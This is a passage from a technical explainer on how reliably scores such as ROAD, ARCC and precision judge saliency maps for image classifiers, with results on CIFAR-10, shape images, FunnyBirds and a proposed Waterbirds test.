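On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the highest alpha for any pixel-removal score was 0.48. That comparison included an edge detector, which ignores the network and was consistently ranked low by the score. Without the edge detector, the highest alpha was 0.37. Removing the least important pixels first, instead of the most important, reversed the ranking of methods and put the edge detector among the best.

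A low alpha could mean that the score is unreliable, or that the best method differs from photograph to photograph. The reversal is harder to reconcile with a reliable score, because both orders are supposed to measure the same thing.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the test to a different kind of score. They joined two photographs from a target class and two from other classes into a two-by-two mosaic, then made a map for the target class. Precision is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the two target photographs. The table gives alpha for the precision rankings of eight saliency methods.

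| Photographs in the mosaic | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The score was fairly consistent for ResNet-50 on easy classes and close to random on dog classes. Fresz and colleagues conclude that their scores are reliable in most cases and can help users choose a method if they look at more than one score.

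A score can also be highly reliable for reasons unrelated to whether the maps are right. On the dogs, a score called sensitivity had an alpha of 0.98 for the four methods that produce negative values. Sensitivity is the share of a map's values on the target photographs that are positive, so a method that rarely outputs negative values will score well wherever it puts the positive ones. B-cos, one of the four, is such a method. The near-perfect agreement may therefore reflect how often the methods output negative values, and it provides little evidence about whether their maps are right.

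Fresz and colleagues warn that if one class always has a background that no other class has, a map can score well by marking the background. A high score is correct in a test of faithfulness, since the network may be using the background, but the score is the same whether the map marks the bird or the water within a photograph. In a mosaic of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, a faithful map could score too low. If the network relies on water, a faithful map for "waterbird" will highlight the photographs of landbirds, and precision will count that as an error.

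### Six shapes on crowded backgrounds

A score can be consistent but wrong, so Domeniconi and colleagues compared scores with known answers, using their images of shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds unrelated to the class. Each image shows one of six shapes (a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty) with a random colour, angle, size and position.

They trained ResNet-18, VGG-11, and the more recent Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny, then made maps with ten methods, including Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, LIME and Integrated Gradients. They measured how close each map came to the known answer by its cosine similarity to a mask of the shape, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. Finally, they calculated how strongly each score correlated with this similarity.

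Average Drop had the lowest correlation of all the scores. The highest belonged to ARCC, a new score that replaces Average Drop with ROAD in Poppi and colleagues' ADCC:

$$\text{ARCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{complexity}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}$$

ROAD here is the confidence after removing the least important pixels minus the confidence after removing the most important ones, averaged over removals of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. A map of uniform half brightness scored low on ROAD and ARCC but not on ADCC.

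Domeniconi and colleagues added the other two terms because ROAD uses only the order of the pixels. They took a Grad-CAM++ map and raised every value to the power of 1/8, which turns 0.01 into 0.56 and makes most of the map look bright. The order stays the same, so ROAD remained at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. The two maps would give a person very different impressions, and ROAD doesn't measure that difference.

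But the shapes may inflate ARCC's correlation with the right answer, because many of them are small by design and ARCC gives small maps higher scores. The known answer is also uncertain, because it marks the whole shape, while a network might recognise a filled square by its corners. A faithful map that covered a quarter of the shape would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the known answer, the same as a map that covered the whole shape and three times its area in background.

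Results on a second dataset, FunnyBirds, give some support to the suspicion about size. According to *ConEx* (2026), the dataset has 500 test images of artificial birds in 50 classes, with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail that the experimenter can remove separately. The FunnyBirds score averages three measures: whether a map covers the parts the network needs, whether the importance it gives each part matches the effect of removing that part, and whether it marks the right parts when the class changes. On these birds, ARCC and ROAD agreed with the known answer about equally well, so the extra terms gave no clear benefit.

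Domeniconi and colleagues then used ARCC to judge their own method, RefineCAM, which multiplies a detailed map from an early layer by the maps from later layers. On ImageNet photographs, it raised the ARCC of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 for ResNet-18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 for Swin-Tiny. Multiplying maps whose values lie between 0 and 1 gives low values everywhere except where all of them are high. Some of the gain may therefore come from maps that highlight less, which score higher on ARCC whether or not they are more faithful.

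### When the background is part of the answer

The shapes dataset is easy to interpret because its backgrounds are uninformative, but this also limits what it can test. The correct map always highlights the object, so a score that only penalized highlighting on the background would do very well. Intersection over union with the shape's outline would look like an excellent measure of faithfulness, even though a faithful map of a classifier that relies on lakes in the background scores zero on it. ARCC's success on the shapes therefore doesn't show how it behaves when the classifier has learned a background shortcut.

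The toy photograph from the sections on confidence, which is 20% bird, 50% water and 30% clutter, gives a rough illustration. One classifier gets contributions of +1 from the bird, +2 from the water and −1 from the clutter, and the other gets +2, +0.1 and −0.1. The table assumes that coherency is perfect, that removing a pixel removes its entire contribution, and that equally ranked pixels are removed evenly.

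| Map | ROAD, relies on water | ARCC, relies on water | ROAD, relies on the bird | ARCC, relies on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird alone | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Water alone | 0.23 | 0.41 | −0.21 | not meaningful |
| Bird and water | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Both scores are higher for the bird-and-water map with the first classifier and for the bird-only map with the second, as they should be. ADCC was higher for the bird-only map with both. With the first classifier, though, ARCC is only very slightly higher for the correct map, because it penalizes large maps and including the water makes the map larger. ARCC also fails when ROAD is negative, because a harmonic mean requires positive numbers. These results assume clean removal, which blended filling may not achieve with a lake.

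A test on real Waterbirds images would settle more questions than this arithmetic. None of these studies proposes such a test, so the design below is an inference from their results.

A test of a score could use the two Waterbirds networks suggested earlier for checking a saliency method. The first can learn only from the background, and the second is trained with random backgrounds. A good score should rank a map of the background first for the first network and a map of the bird first for the second. A score that is higher for small maps or recognisable objects would rank the bird map first for both.

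The experimenter would have to confirm what each network relies on before scoring any maps, because a network may not use the background shortcut. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports dropping Waterbirds from a planned benchmark for methods that break a network's features into concepts. The three models involved (DINOv2, a vision transformer and SigLIP) did not seem to pick up the shortcut, and their Waterbirds results were too noisy to use. The experimenter could check for the shortcut by swapping the background behind each bird, then the bird in front of each background, and measuring how much each swap changes the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit.

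These swaps would also supply the known answer for networks that use both the bird and the background. Suppose changing the background shifts the difference between the logits by 4 and changing the bird shifts it by 1. If the two effects roughly add up, as Kirichenko and colleagues found on Waterbirds, about 80% of a faithful map's total value should lie on the background. The experimenter could train networks with different degrees of bias to get a range of known answers, then check which scores follow them.

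Using the outlines of the birds, an experimenter computing a pixel-removal score could replace a removed lake with forest from another training photograph. The network has at least seen that forest before, although a half-replaced background would still look odd. The swaps would not reveal which part of the water mattered. To test that, the experimenter would have to add a smaller cue, such as waves in one corner of the lake.
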